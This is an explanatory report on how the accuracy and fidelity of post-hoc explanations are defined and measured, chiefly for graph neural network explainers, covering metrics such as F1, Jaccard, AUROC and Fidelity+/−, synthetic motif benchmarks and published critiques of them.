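# Explanation accuracy and fidelity: checking post-hoc explanations against known reasons

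## What it means for an explanation to be accurate

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output. It can come from a separate method or from the model itself. People mainly want such explanations for neural networks, whose calculations are too long and tangled to read as reasons. A post-hoc explanation can be false. It is accurate if the reasons it names are the ones that produced the output.

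A standard example uses MUTAG, a dataset of 188 molecules, each labeled as mutagenic (causing mutations) or not. Researchers train a classifier on these molecules. When it labels a molecule mutagenic, a second program, the explainer, highlights the atoms and bonds it rates as most responsible for that label. In *GNNExplainer* (2019), which introduced one of the earliest explainers for this kind of classifier, the highlighted parts are a ring of carbon atoms and the chemical groups NH2 and NO2. The paper counts the highlighting as correct on the grounds that these groups are known to be mutagenic.

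That justification is a fact about molecules, whereas the explainer was supposed to describe the classifier. *XGNN* (2020), which explains a classifier by generating graphs that score highly for a given class, states that MUTAG has no ground truth for interpretations. Its results also raise the possibility that a trained network treats chlorine as a sign that a molecule is harmless. If a classifier labelled a molecule mutagenic because it contained no chlorine, highlighting the NO2 group would be chemically sound but would misstate the classifier's reason. Explainers also disagree with each other. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) shows several of them highlighting different bonds of one mutagenic molecule, and it too judges them against the chemistry, in this case a benzene ring with an NO2 group.

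### Graph networks and the forms of explanation

The classifier in this example is a graph neural network (GNN), which takes as input a graph made up of nodes connected by edges. Here, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it, such as its atom type. Each layer updates every node's list by combining it with the lists of the node's neighbours, using weights learned in training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) calls this message passing. After *k* layers, a node's list carries information from everything within *k* steps of it. To classify the whole graph, a readout step merges all the nodes' lists, for instance by averaging them, and a final classifier turns the result into a score for each class. The same edge can carry information at several layers, which is one reason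 its contribution to the final score is hard to work out and people use explainers.

Explanations come in several forms. A feature attribution gives every part of the input an importance score. Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, moves in small steps from a blank input to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. A selection is the part of the input that the explainer identifies as important, such as a subgraph or a set of words in a text. GNNExplainer works towards a selection by learning a mask that hides as much of the graph as possible while preserving the prediction. An explanation can also be written in words. *GraphXAIN* (2024) turns a subgraph and its importance scores into a short narrative, and language models can write out reasons for their own answers.

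An explanation's form limits what it can get right. A selection of bonds cannot express that the NO2 group counts only when a carbon ring is present. Importance scores have a similar limitation. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, compare them to a first-order approximation of a complicated function, which misses how features interact. A sentence can state an interaction, but the interaction it states may not exist.

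A small decision tree needs no separate explanation, because a reader can follow its branches. More complex models are often explained by a post-hoc explainer, which Dai and colleagues warn may misrepresent the model's inner workings because it is separate from the model.

### The NIST principle

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included correctness in its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). Three of the principles are that a system should give reasons for its outputs, that its intended audience should be able to understand those reasons, and that it should operate only within the limits of its design and its own confidence. The other principle, explanation accuracy, requires that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output" or accurately reflects the system's process. Without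 it, a system could meet the first two with a clear story that had nothing to do with how it worked.

Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. Suppose the classifier calls a harmless molecule mutagenic because the molecule contains an NO2 group. The decision is wrong, but an explainer that highlights the NO2 group has explained it correctly. A correct label can also come with a false explanation. Developers need this distinction when they look for the cause of an error, because an explainer that highlighted only good reasons would be useless when the model had used a bad one.

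The principle also allows different levels of detail. In an example from Phillips and colleagues, a neuroscience professor explains a new finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and friends with no training, and the simpler versions leave out nuances. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes accuracy harder to measure. An explainer that highlights the NO2 group and omits the ring may have simplified or made a mistake, and Phillips and colleagues offer no rule for telling which. They acknowledge that measures of accuracy may not be universal or absolute. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) go further in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a position paper on models that process language. They argue that any explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and that for some inputs it will therefore depart from what the model did. They want researchers to ask how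 faithful an explanation method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is strictly faithful.

### The task's reason and the model's reason

An explanation can be right about why a label is correct or about why a model made its prediction, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from confusing the two. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground-truth explanation, meaning an explanation that researchers take as known and use as an answer key. The first identifies the features responsible for the correct label in the process that generated the data. The second identifies the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the correct relationship. The first is a *task rationale* and the second is a *model rationale*,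 where a rationale is the set of input parts, or the stated reason, that accounts for an output.

The task rationale and the model rationale differ whenever a model reaches the right label through a spurious cue. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes an image classifier trained on pictures that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The classifier had learned the backgrounds, so it still sorted test pictures of skies and bamboo forests with 97 percent accuracy when they contained no animals. When such a model labels a picture "bird", the task rationale is the bird, but the model rationale is, at least in large part, the sky. An explanation that highlights the bird therefore looks correct but is wrong about the model.

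McCloskey and colleagues found the same thing in molecules, using labels generated from a rule they had chosen. They relabelled a dataset of candidate molecules for binding to the protein ADRB2 according to a hypothesis about what binding requires: a benzene ring with a two-carbon chain leading to a charged amine group, NH2+. This gave 934 binders and 14,290 non-binders. A graph network trained on these labels reached an AUC of 1.0 on held-out molecules. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen binder scores higher than a randomly chosen non-binder, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They then measured how often an atom that belongs to the rule gets a higher importance score than an atom that does not. This attribution AUC was 0.11. The scores consistently picked out only the NH2+ group.

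A result like that could mean either that Integrated Gradients, which produced the scores, described the network badly or that the network never learned the rule. McCloskey and colleagues tested this by slightly changing a molecule so that it no longer satisfied the rule. The network scored the original 0.999 for binding and the altered molecule 0.995. So the network was not following the rule, and the importance scores that matched the task rationale so poorly were evidence of that fault. The paper states that attribution AUC does not measure whether attributions are correct, because an attribution method has to be faithful to the model's behaviour rather than to what the analyst expects.

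The paper also treats the success of such altered molecules as confirming that the scores were faithful, which is a little strong. The alteration shows that the network did not need something the rule requires, but not that the network used only NH2+.

An explanation is accurate in NIST's sense if it matches the model rationale. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What Matters* that a GNN may have learned patterns that differ from the labels people define, and that explanations must reflect the model's behaviour, "not the oracle". The task rationale still matters to anyone who hopes to learn chemistry from a network, as McCloskey and colleagues hoped to, but an accurate explanation can reveal chemistry only if the network has learned some, which has to be checked separately. Molecular benchmarks such as the one in *NICE* (2026) still judge explanations against the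 task rationale, using NO2 and NH2 groups as the ground truth.

### Plausibility

A third standard, whether an explanation convinces people, is easier to apply than either of these because one can ask them. Jacovi and Goldberg call this plausibility and contrast it with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no way to notice the problem and the decision has legal consequences.

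Plausible explanations often agree with the task rationale, but plausibility and agreement are different properties. People find the bird a convincing reason for the label "bird", and they are right about the task. But people can also find a false reason convincing, and a pattern that an experimenter has planted in a graph can determine the label without looking like a reason to anyone. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the power to convince, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful. This confusion is especially likely when explanations are in words. Developers can train a text generator on explanations that people wrote, but Jacovi and Goldberg observe that this training targets plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

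Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject answer keys written by people, because these record what the model *should* have done, and an explanation method has to work on the model's mistakes as well.

They also distrust studies that measure whether explanations help users with a task. In their hypothetical example, an explainer highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their performance improves even though the highlighting doesn't show how the model used the text.

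### Accuracy where the reason is known, fidelity where it is not

Since they can't rely on human judgement, researchers use two kinds of measurement, and the survey by Dai and colleagues explains when each applies. Where the rationale is known, researchers measure explanation accuracy by comparing the parts that the explainer identified with "the real causes of the label". Where no ground-truth explanation exists, they measure the fidelity of the identified substructures, which is how well the explanation matches the model's behaviour. The usual way to measure fidelity is to change the input and observe the output. If an explainer has found the part of a molecule that matters, removing that part should lower the model's score, and keeping only that part should preserve it.

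Explanation accuracy and fidelity can naturally be read as the same quantity, measured directly in the laboratory and indirectly everywhere else. Phillips and colleagues encourage this reading when they call explanation accuracy "closely related" to work on fidelity and list studies that delete important pixels from an image as evaluations of accuracy. There is also a good argument for it. If a chemical bond helped to produce a model's output, removing the bond should change the output, and this test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about chemistry.

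The survey's wording is a problem because the real causes of the label are the task rationale, while fidelity concerns the model. Dai and colleagues connect the two by assuming that a GNN must capture the planted pattern in a synthetic dataset to train successfully. The ADRB2 network trained successfully by the usual test but had not captured its rule. Its molecules came from a real collection, in which chemical fragments tend to occur together, and a purpose-built graph may offer fewer shortcuts. For a network like ADRB2's, a perfect explainer would score badly on accuracy against the task but could score well on fidelity.

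Even if the answer key held the model's rationale, fidelity might still conflict with it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests which erase parts of the input assume that the parts contribute independently, an assumption they decline to endorse. A model that follows a rule such as "ether and phenyl" violates this assumption, because erasing either group can lower the score as far as erasing both. An explanation that names only half the rule may therefore pass the test. Erasure can also produce an invalid input. McCloskey and colleagues note that removing an atom may leave a molecule that breaks the rules of valency, and the prediction may then change because the molecule is invalid rather than because the atom is missing.

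Phillips and colleagues report that Slack and others built classifiers to behave one way on real data and another way on the slightly altered inputs that an explainer sends, which hides the model's bias from the explainer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude more generally that explanations can reach similar fidelity scores while giving inconsistent or misleading accounts of the same model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

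Fidelity could still agree closely with accuracy in most cases that matter. The survey's approach cannot show whether it does, because it reserves fidelity for cases where the model's reasons are unknown, and a high score for a false explanation would go unnoticed there. Testing the agreement requires fidelity scores for explanations of a model whose reasons are known.

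## How accuracy and fidelity are calculated

A small example shows how accuracy and fidelity are calculated. A graph has 30 edges. Researchers planted five of them as a ring that determines the graph's label, and the other 25 don't affect the label. A GNN has learned to classify such graphs, and an explainer selects five edges as the reason for the GNN's output on this one. Four of those five edges belong to the ring.

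The five ring edges serve as the answer key. They are a task rationale, which may differ from the model rationale. In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey whose definitions several later papers adopt, Yuan, Yu and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether a GNN predicts in the expected way. But they treat the rules for building a dataset as reasonable approximations of the ground truth.

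### Accuracy against an answer key

Precision is the share of the edges named by the explainer that are in the key. Recall is the share of the key's edges that the explainer named. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower of the two when they differ. The Jaccard index is the number of edges in both the explanation and the key, divided by the number in either. Edit distance is the number of edges that must be added or deleted to turn the explanation into the key, so lower is better. Plain accuracy is the share of all edges in the graph that the explainer classified correctly, including the filler edges it rightly left out.

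| Measure | Five edges named, four right | No edges named | All 30 edges named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | undefined | 0.17 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Jaccard index | 0.67 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Edit distance | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Plain accuracy is a poor measure when the key is small. An explainer that selects no edges still scores 0.83 because it correctly leaves out all 25 filler edges, and it would score 0.98 in a 300-edge graph with the same ring. F1 and Jaccard don't count filler edges that the explainer left out, so an empty explanation scores 0 on both. The two measures always rank explanations of the same graph in the same order, since Jaccard equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1), but Jaccard is lower for partial matches. Some versions of edit distance compare the shapes of two graphs rather than their particular edges, so a five-edge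 ring elsewhere in the graph would match the key perfectly.

A graph can also have more than one valid key. In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) compute the Jaccard index against every valid key and keep the highest result. For MUTAG, they count a carbon ring with an NH2 group and a carbon ring with an NO2 group as equally valid. This avoids penalizing an explainer for choosing one valid key over another. But if a molecule contained both groups and the classifier used only NO2, an explanation consisting of the ring and NH2 would still get a perfect score. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a trained model may use only one of several valid rationales.

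Papers use different formulas for "accuracy". In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a separate survey with the same main title as Yuan's, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) define it as precision, the number of correct edges divided by the number of named edges. An explainer could therefore get a perfect score by naming a single ring edge. They classify the measure under plausibility rather than faithfulness because people decide which edges count as correct.

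Most explainers give every edge an importance score, so the evaluator has to decide how many of the top edges count as the explanation. According to Li, Yang and colleagues, studies that use accuracy usually take as many edges as the key contains. Precision, recall and F1 are then always equal, because the explanation and the key are the same size. This choice is convenient and stops an explainer from scoring better by naming very few edges, but it reveals the size of the key, which nobody would know outside a benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues instead keep the top 25 percent of the nodes, features or edges. In the 30-edge graph that means seven or eight edges, so even a perfect ranking couldn't get a Jaccard index above 0.71.

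AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be calculated without choosing a cutoff. It measures how often an edge in the key ranks above an edge outside it. This is the attribution AUC that McCloskey and colleagues used on the ADRB2 network, applied to edges instead of atoms. Yuan and colleagues used it on BA-Shapes, a synthetic dataset with house-shaped motifs. The explainer GNN-LRP scored 0.92, GNNExplainer 0.88, and DeepLift, a method borrowed from image models, 0.57, barely better than guessing. Yuan and colleagues left out SubgraphX because it returns a subgraph without a score for each edge.

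A bad explanation can still have a high AUROC. Suppose an explainer ranks five filler edges at the top of the 30-edge graph, then the five ring edges, then the remaining filler. Each ring edge outranks 20 of the 25 filler edges, so AUROC is 0.8, but a user who looked at the top five edges would see only filler.

### Fidelity+ and Fidelity−

Fidelity needs no key. Yuan and colleagues define it with two comparisons. Let *G* be the full graph, *E* the edges that the explainer named, and *f* the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted on the full graph. Then, averaging over all the graphs in the test:

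Fidelity+ = average of [*f*(*G*) − *f*(*G* without *E*)]

Fidelity− = average of [*f*(*G*) − *f*(*E* alone)]

Suppose the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.95 on the full 30-edge graph, 0.40 without the five edges named as important, and 0.90 on those five edges alone. Fidelity+ is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and higher is better. Fidelity− is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and lower is better. Fidelity+ is negative if the probability rises when the named edges are removed, and Fidelity− is negative if it rises when all the other edges are removed. SubgraphX had a negative Fidelity− on several of Yuan's datasets.

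The label version has the same form, except that *f* is 1 if the model still outputs its original class and 0 otherwise. With two classes, the fall to 0.40 changes the label, so label Fidelity+ for this graph is 1, and label Fidelity− is 0. If the probability had fallen only to 0.55, the label would not have changed, so label Fidelity+ would have been 0, but probability Fidelity+ would have been 0.40. Yuan and colleagues call the probability version more sensitive for this reason.

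*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) lets users compare the new output with either the model's original prediction (the "model" setting) or the true label (the "phenomenon" setting). In the phenomenon setting, a removal counts if it changes whether the model is right. The two settings agree when the original prediction is correct but can differ when it is wrong. For example, if a removal moves a model with several classes from one wrong class to another, the output has changed but the phenomenon score is 0. Only the model setting fits NIST's definition of explanation accuracy.

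Amara and colleagues call an explanation necessary if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if it leads to the prediction on its own. A high Fidelity+ indicates necessity and a low Fidelity− indicates sufficiency. An explanation can have one property without the other. If a graph contained two copies of the ring, either copy might be sufficient, but neither would be necessary, because the model could still use the other. On ten real datasets, most of the twelve explainers they tested scored well on sufficiency, but only three reached a Fidelity+ above 0.6 in any setting.

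To get a single number, Amara and colleagues propose the characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−. With equal weights it is

2 × Fidelity+ × (1 − Fidelity−) ÷ (Fidelity+ + 1 − Fidelity−).

For the 30-edge graph this gives 2 × 0.55 × 0.95 ÷ 1.50, or 0.70. The harmonic mean is low whenever either component is low, and it makes sense only when both are positive. The label scores that Amara and colleagues use cannot be negative, but the probability version of Fidelity+ can.

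Neither fidelity score means much without a comparison. Yuan and colleagues gave edges random importance scores and measured the result on BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset in which every graph contains either a house or a five-node ring. They ran the comparison at a sparsity of 0.7. Sparsity is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out, so each explanation covered 30 percent of the graph. (The five-edge explanation of the 30-edge graph has a sparsity of 0.83.)

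| Method | Fidelity+ (higher is better) | Fidelity− (lower is better) | Characterization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| SubgraphX | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| PGExplainer | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The fidelity figures come from Yuan and colleagues, and the characterization scores are calculated from them with the equal-weight formula. Random edges give a Fidelity+ of 0.49, close to the 0.55 in the worked example. Removing 30 percent of a graph at random will often damage the motif, and it may also give the model an input unlike its training data (out-of-distribution). PGExplainer has the best Fidelity− of the four but a Fidelity+ far worse than chance, so either score alone would give the wrong impression of it.

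Yuan and colleagues take the fact that explainers generally beat random selection as a sign that the fidelity metrics are correct. This is weak evidence because several of these explainers choose edges by measuring how the output changes. They ought to do well on a test that measures the same thing, whether or not they have found the model's reason.

### Other conventions and other names

Dai and colleagues use the names Fidelity+ and Fidelity− for different procedures. Their Fidelity+ empties the input and then adds features back, starting with the most important, and a faster rise in the prediction is better. Their Fidelity− removes edges in order of importance, and a faster fall is better. Their plus score is therefore closer to Yuan's minus score, and vice versa. Yuan's convention is more common, and the rest of this report follows it.

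Other papers use different names for the scores or reverse their direction. Li, Yang and colleagues describe an "inverse fidelity", which is the model's accuracy on the explanations minus its accuracy on the original graphs. It resembles the label version of Fidelity− with the sign reversed. Agarwal and colleagues keep only the explanation, as for Fidelity−, but compare the model's probabilities for all classes. Their unfaithfulness score is 1 − e^(−KL), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score is 0 when the probabilities are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. For the 30-edge graph with two classes, it is about 0.02.

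*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses "explanation accuracy" for the share of test graphs on which the model makes the same prediction from the explanation alone. This is a measure of fidelity because it doesn't compare explanations with known reasons. The name is the most confusing one because it could be mistaken for a measure of that agreement.

Researchers who work on text use different names for the same subtractions. Comprehensiveness (Fidelity+) is the fall in the model's score after removing the words in the explanation. Sufficiency (Fidelity−) is the fall after keeping only those words. Suppose a classifier gives "a dull plot rescued by superb acting" a 0.92 probability of being positive, and the explanation is the word "superb". If the probability is 0.30 without that word and 0.97 with that word alone, comprehensiveness is 0.62 and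 sufficiency is −0.05. The name "sufficiency" is awkward because a *lower* score means that the words are more nearly sufficient.

Yuan and colleagues turned sentences into graphs, with a node for each word and edges for the grammatical links between words. They then calculated Fidelity+ and Fidelity− on these graphs. One reason they gave was that people can judge explanations made of words more easily than those made of atoms.

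### Fidelity of a surrogate model

In another, apparently older sense, fidelity is how often a surrogate agrees with the original model, and calculating it involves no removal. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that researchers train to imitate a complicated one and then use as the explanation. If a tree gives the same label as a GNN on 96 of 100 molecules, its fidelity is 0.96. Because the tree is compared with the GNN's outputs, it should copy the GNN's mistakes too. Li, Yang and colleagues list disagreement between the two models' labels among the measures of faithfulness.

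A surrogate can imitate the whole model or only its behaviour near one input. For the local kind, Dai and colleagues describe adding small amounts of noise to an input, recording the original model's predictions, and fitting a simple model to the results. In their notation, *f* is the original model, *f*′ a candidate surrogate and π the neighbourhood of the input. One chooses the *f*′ that minimizes

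L(*f*, *f*′, π) + Ω(*f*′),

where L is how badly the surrogate matches the original in that neighbourhood and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

Two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. If every molecule in a test set had either both an NO2 group and a carbon ring or neither, a tree that checked only for the ring would agree perfectly with a network that used only the NO2 group. The tree's fidelity would be 1, even though it would explain the network's predictions incorrectly. Testing both models on a molecule with a ring but no NO2 group would reveal the difference, so fidelity depends heavily on which inputs researchers use for the comparison.

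### When the model does not use the whole motif

Suppose the GNN's output in the 30-edge example depends on only three of the ring's edges. An explainer that names exactly those three has described the model correctly, but against the five-edge key it gets a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. The earlier explanation, with four ring edges and one filler edge, gets a higher F1 of 0.80, even though the model ignores the filler edge and at least one of those four ring edges.

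Requiring the explanation to match the key's size makes this worse. The explainer must then select five edges, including two that the model does not use. If those two happen to be the other ring edges, F1 rises to 1, even though the explanation is less accurate about the model than before. Fidelity works better here. Because the output depends only on the three edges, selecting them alone gives the same Fidelity+ as selecting the whole ring, and a Fidelity− of 0.

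Now suppose that the GNN has to separate graphs with a ring from graphs with a house, and that it has learned to detect only houses. It outputs "ring" whenever there is no house. An explainer that selects the whole ring gets an F1 of 1, but the ring had no part in the output. Removing it leaves a graph that still has no house, so the output stays the same and Fidelity+ is correctly 0. The GNN outputs "ring" because the house is absent, and an explainer can't express that by selecting edges.

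Fidelity− does not show whether the model is only outputting its default class. The model outputs "ring" on the ring alone, which gives a perfect Fidelity− of 0, but five filler edges or no edges at all would also give 0. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of the same problem. Each of four nodes has a number, and the model outputs class 1 if the numbers add up to zero or more. An explanation is tested by setting the numbers outside it to zero. If the explanation is empty, all four numbers become zero and the model outputs class 1, so the explanation passes as sufficient. If one of the numbers were set to −1 instead of zero, the sum would be negative and the empty explanation would fail.

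A fidelity score depends on what replaces the removed input. Zero and the average value are common choices, but neither is neutral for every model. *ZORRO* instead fills the unselected features with random values and measures how often the prediction stays the same, one of several proposed fixes for fidelity. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) still lists fidelity, sparsity and the Jaccard index as standard metrics. It hides nodes and treats the graph's structure as fixed.

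An accuracy score may have little to do with the model, as a result from Amara and colleagues shows. One of the methods they tested was PageRank, which rates edges by their position in the graph relative to the node in question and ignores the GNN's calculations. Yet on synthetic datasets it produced the most accurate explanations of all the methods, as measured by F1 against the planted motif. PageRank may be good at finding motifs close to a node, but that can't be evidence about why a particular network gave its output.

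### The whole-input problem

Fidelity can miss an error that comparison with an answer key would reveal. If the explainer names all 30 edges, the model's output on the explanation alone is the same as its output on the full graph, so Fidelity− is exactly 0. More generally, Funke and colleagues point out that the entire input is always a valid explanation if validity means preserving the prediction.

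Fidelity+ is usually high as well, because removing an explanation that names the whole graph removes every edge. If the original model gives its class a probability of 0.30 on a graph with no edges, Fidelity+ is 0.65 and the characterization score is 0.79. The five-edge explanation, which was mostly right, got 0.55 and 0.70. Naming the whole graph therefore gives better results on all three scores, even though it doesn't identify which edges matter. Only its low F1 of 0.29 reflects this problem. Fidelity+ isn't high if the model outputs the class by default, because it then stays at 0 even when every edge is removed.

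Researchers therefore control for explanation size. Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing explainers at the same sparsity, for instance by having each select the same percentage of the input. Li, Yang and colleagues object that the effect of a given percentage depends on the input. Removing half the edges may not affect the prediction for a node with many neighbours but may change it completely for a node with few. Amara and colleagues instead fix the number of edges, usually at ten, partly because people cannot make sense of a large explanation.

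Both controls make the comparison between explainers fairer, but neither establishes how large the true explanation is. With a limit of ten edges, an explainer could name the ring and five irrelevant edges and score the same fidelity as one that named only the ring. With a limit of three, no explainer could name the whole ring, even if the model used all of it. A model that uses five edges has a rationale of a definite size, which fidelity scores alone don't reveal. Amara and colleagues accept that there is no such thing as a "good" size for an explanation, but that applies when the reader's needs set the size.

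Surrogates need a size limit for a similar reason. A surrogate as complicated as the original model could copy it perfectly but would be just as hard to understand. The complexity penalty Ω in Dai and colleagues' formula is meant to prevent this, and someone has to choose its weight.

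## Benchmarks whose answer key comes from the data

A trained network does not provide a record of the true reasons for its predictions. Funke and colleagues compare collecting the true explanation of a prediction to asking the model what it was thinking about, which they call impossible. Researchers measuring explanation accuracy therefore usually take the answer key from the data. They may plant a pattern that determines the label. They may also use chemists' knowledge of which chemical groups make a molecule mutagenic, or human annotations of the relevant words in a text or the object in a picture.

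These answer keys all give the reason a label is correct for the task, so they can test an explanation of the model only if the model learned the same reason. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, warns that it is not always clear whether the model used the ground truth at all.

### Houses and rings

The best-known answer keys for GNNs come from the 2019 paper that introduced GNNExplainer. In its synthetic datasets, copies of a motif, a small subgraph with a fixed shape, are attached to randomly chosen nodes of a base graph that serves as filler. The motif is the answer key because it determines the label.

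In BA-Shapes, the base is a Barabási-Albert graph, which grows one node at a time, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. The motif is a house, a four-node square with a fifth node as the roof. The base and houses form one graph of 700 nodes, and the GNN classifies each node as part of the base or as the top, middle or bottom of a house. Tree-Cycles has a balanced binary tree as its base and six-node rings as its motifs, and the GNN classifies each node as part of the tree or part of a ring. In both datasets, the answer key for a node in a motif is the motif around it. BA-2Motifs, introduced with PGExplainer in 2020, consists of 1,000 separate graphs with about 25 nodes each. Half contain a house and half contain a five-node ring, and the GNN classifies the whole graph.

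The GNNExplainer paper evaluated explainers on these datasets by how well they recovered the motifs. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that the papers on PGExplainer, PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX then did the same on these datasets or close variants. GNNExplainer's AUROC on BA-Shapes in the comparison by Yuan and colleagues also measures motif recovery. Treating it as a measure of explanation accuracy assumes that a GNN that classifies the nodes well must have found the house motifs.

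### Five objections

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) challenged that assumption in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. Chaszczewicz summarizes their objections, and a later paper co-written by two of the three demonstrates some of them in a real network. That paper, *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022), introduced a GNN in which every step is a small decision tree, so a person can read the rule it has learned. DT+GNN classifies the standard benchmarks about as accurately as an ordinary GNN. An ordinary GNN may learn other rules, so DT+GNN's rules show which shortcuts a benchmark allows, but not which ones a given network uses.

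A network may recognize only one of two motifs and output the other class by default, as DT+GNN did on BA-2Motifs. It output "house" if at least five nodes had the state it had learned for house nodes, and "ring" otherwise. Its test accuracy was 1.00. When Müller and colleagues computed importance scores for a graph with a ring, only one ring node scored highly. They call that explanation incorrect, but highlighting the full ring would have been just as wrong, because the network had never learned to recognize rings.

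**Redundant evidence.** A network can often identify a motif from part of it, and an explainer should then highlight only that part. Tree-Cycles is an extreme case. In a balanced binary tree, the leaves have one neighbour, the root has two and every other node has three. Nearly all nodes with exactly two neighbours are therefore in rings, and DT+GNN learned to detect nodes next to such a node, which took only two layers. Two layers carry information only two steps, and the opposite side of a six-node ring is three steps away, so no node in a ring received information from the whole ring. An explanation that included every ring node within two steps would still have a recall of only 5/6.

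Tree-Grid, a sister dataset with three-by-three grids as its motifs, has the same problem. DT+GNN classified a corner node without information from the opposite corner. On BA-Shapes, DT+GNN began by picking out nodes with at most three edges, which works because the base graph is more densely connected than the houses. The answer key includes no part of the base graph. Himmelhuber and colleagues (2021) likewise found that the house motif is not consistently the most informative explanation.

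**Trivially correct explanations.** Some answer keys are so easy to find that a program can score well without using the network. For example, the other four nodes of a house are all within two steps of its roof, so returning a roof node's nearest neighbours recovers much of the key. PageRank also succeeded this way in the tests by Amara and colleagues. Unlike the previous two objections, which mostly concern low scores, this one concerns high scores.

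**Weak models.** If a GNN has learned its task badly, an explainer that misses the motif may be describing the network correctly. Synthetic benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because GNNs tend to solve them almost perfectly, but benchmarks made of real molecules do not. On Mutagenicity, which contains 4,337 compounds, the ordinary GNN that Müller and colleagues tested reached an accuracy of 0.81. It misclassified about one molecule in five, and a chemist's reasons are an unreliable answer key for explaining those errors.

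**Mismatched architectures.** A network's design can force it to process parts of the graph that have nothing to do with the label. With message passing, the house node connected to the base also takes in information from the base. If this changes the output, an accurate explanation has to include the connecting edge, but scoring against the answer key will count that edge as an error.

Researchers can check for a weak model by measuring its accuracy, and for a trivial answer key by scoring PageRank or a nearest-neighbour rule against it. A default class or redundant evidence is harder to detect because the network may still have perfect accuracy.

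### Replacement datasets

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer recommended improving planted answer keys rather than abandoning them, because they trusted fidelity tests less. Removing one of two interchangeable motifs leaves the prediction unchanged, and removal produces out-of-distribution graphs.

They built three datasets to avoid the problems above. In Infection, some nodes of a random directed graph are infected, and the GNN has to predict how many steps separate each node from the nearest infected one. The natural answer key is the shortest path between the two. If there is only one such path, every edge on it is necessary, because cutting any of them would increase the distance. An explanation method could not succeed by just naming a node's nearest neighbours, since most of them are not on the path.

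The Negative Evidence dataset (called "saturation" in the study's code) has ten red nodes, ten blue nodes and 1,980 white ones. The GNN has to predict whether a white node has more red or more blue neighbours. If a node has three red neighbours and one blue, the red ones are evidence for the answer and the blue one is evidence against it, so a good explanation has to distinguish the two. The other dataset, Community, uses the usual term for a set of nodes with more links to each other than to the rest of the graph.

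Chaszczewicz reports that the two explainers designed for graphs, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, did not perform well on these datasets. Gradient-based methods, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input, gave mixed results, and no method did well on all three datasets. These results were worse than those on older benchmarks had suggested. The new answer keys, however, are still task rationales. The datasets make it harder for a network to succeed for the wrong reason, but whether a particular network has done so must still be inferred from its accuracy. Amara and colleagues report that the networks in the study had test accuracies from 0.81 to 1.00.

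Agarwal and colleagues turned the idea into a generator, ShapeGGen, part of their GraphXAI library. It grows a small random graph around each of many copies of a motif, then joins these graphs into one large graph so that every node has at least one motif touching its immediate neighbourhood. The node's label depends on that number of motifs. In the basic two-class version, which has more than 10,000 nodes and uses houses as motifs, the GNN has to distinguish nodes with one house nearby from nodes with two, so detecting a house is not enough to classify a node.

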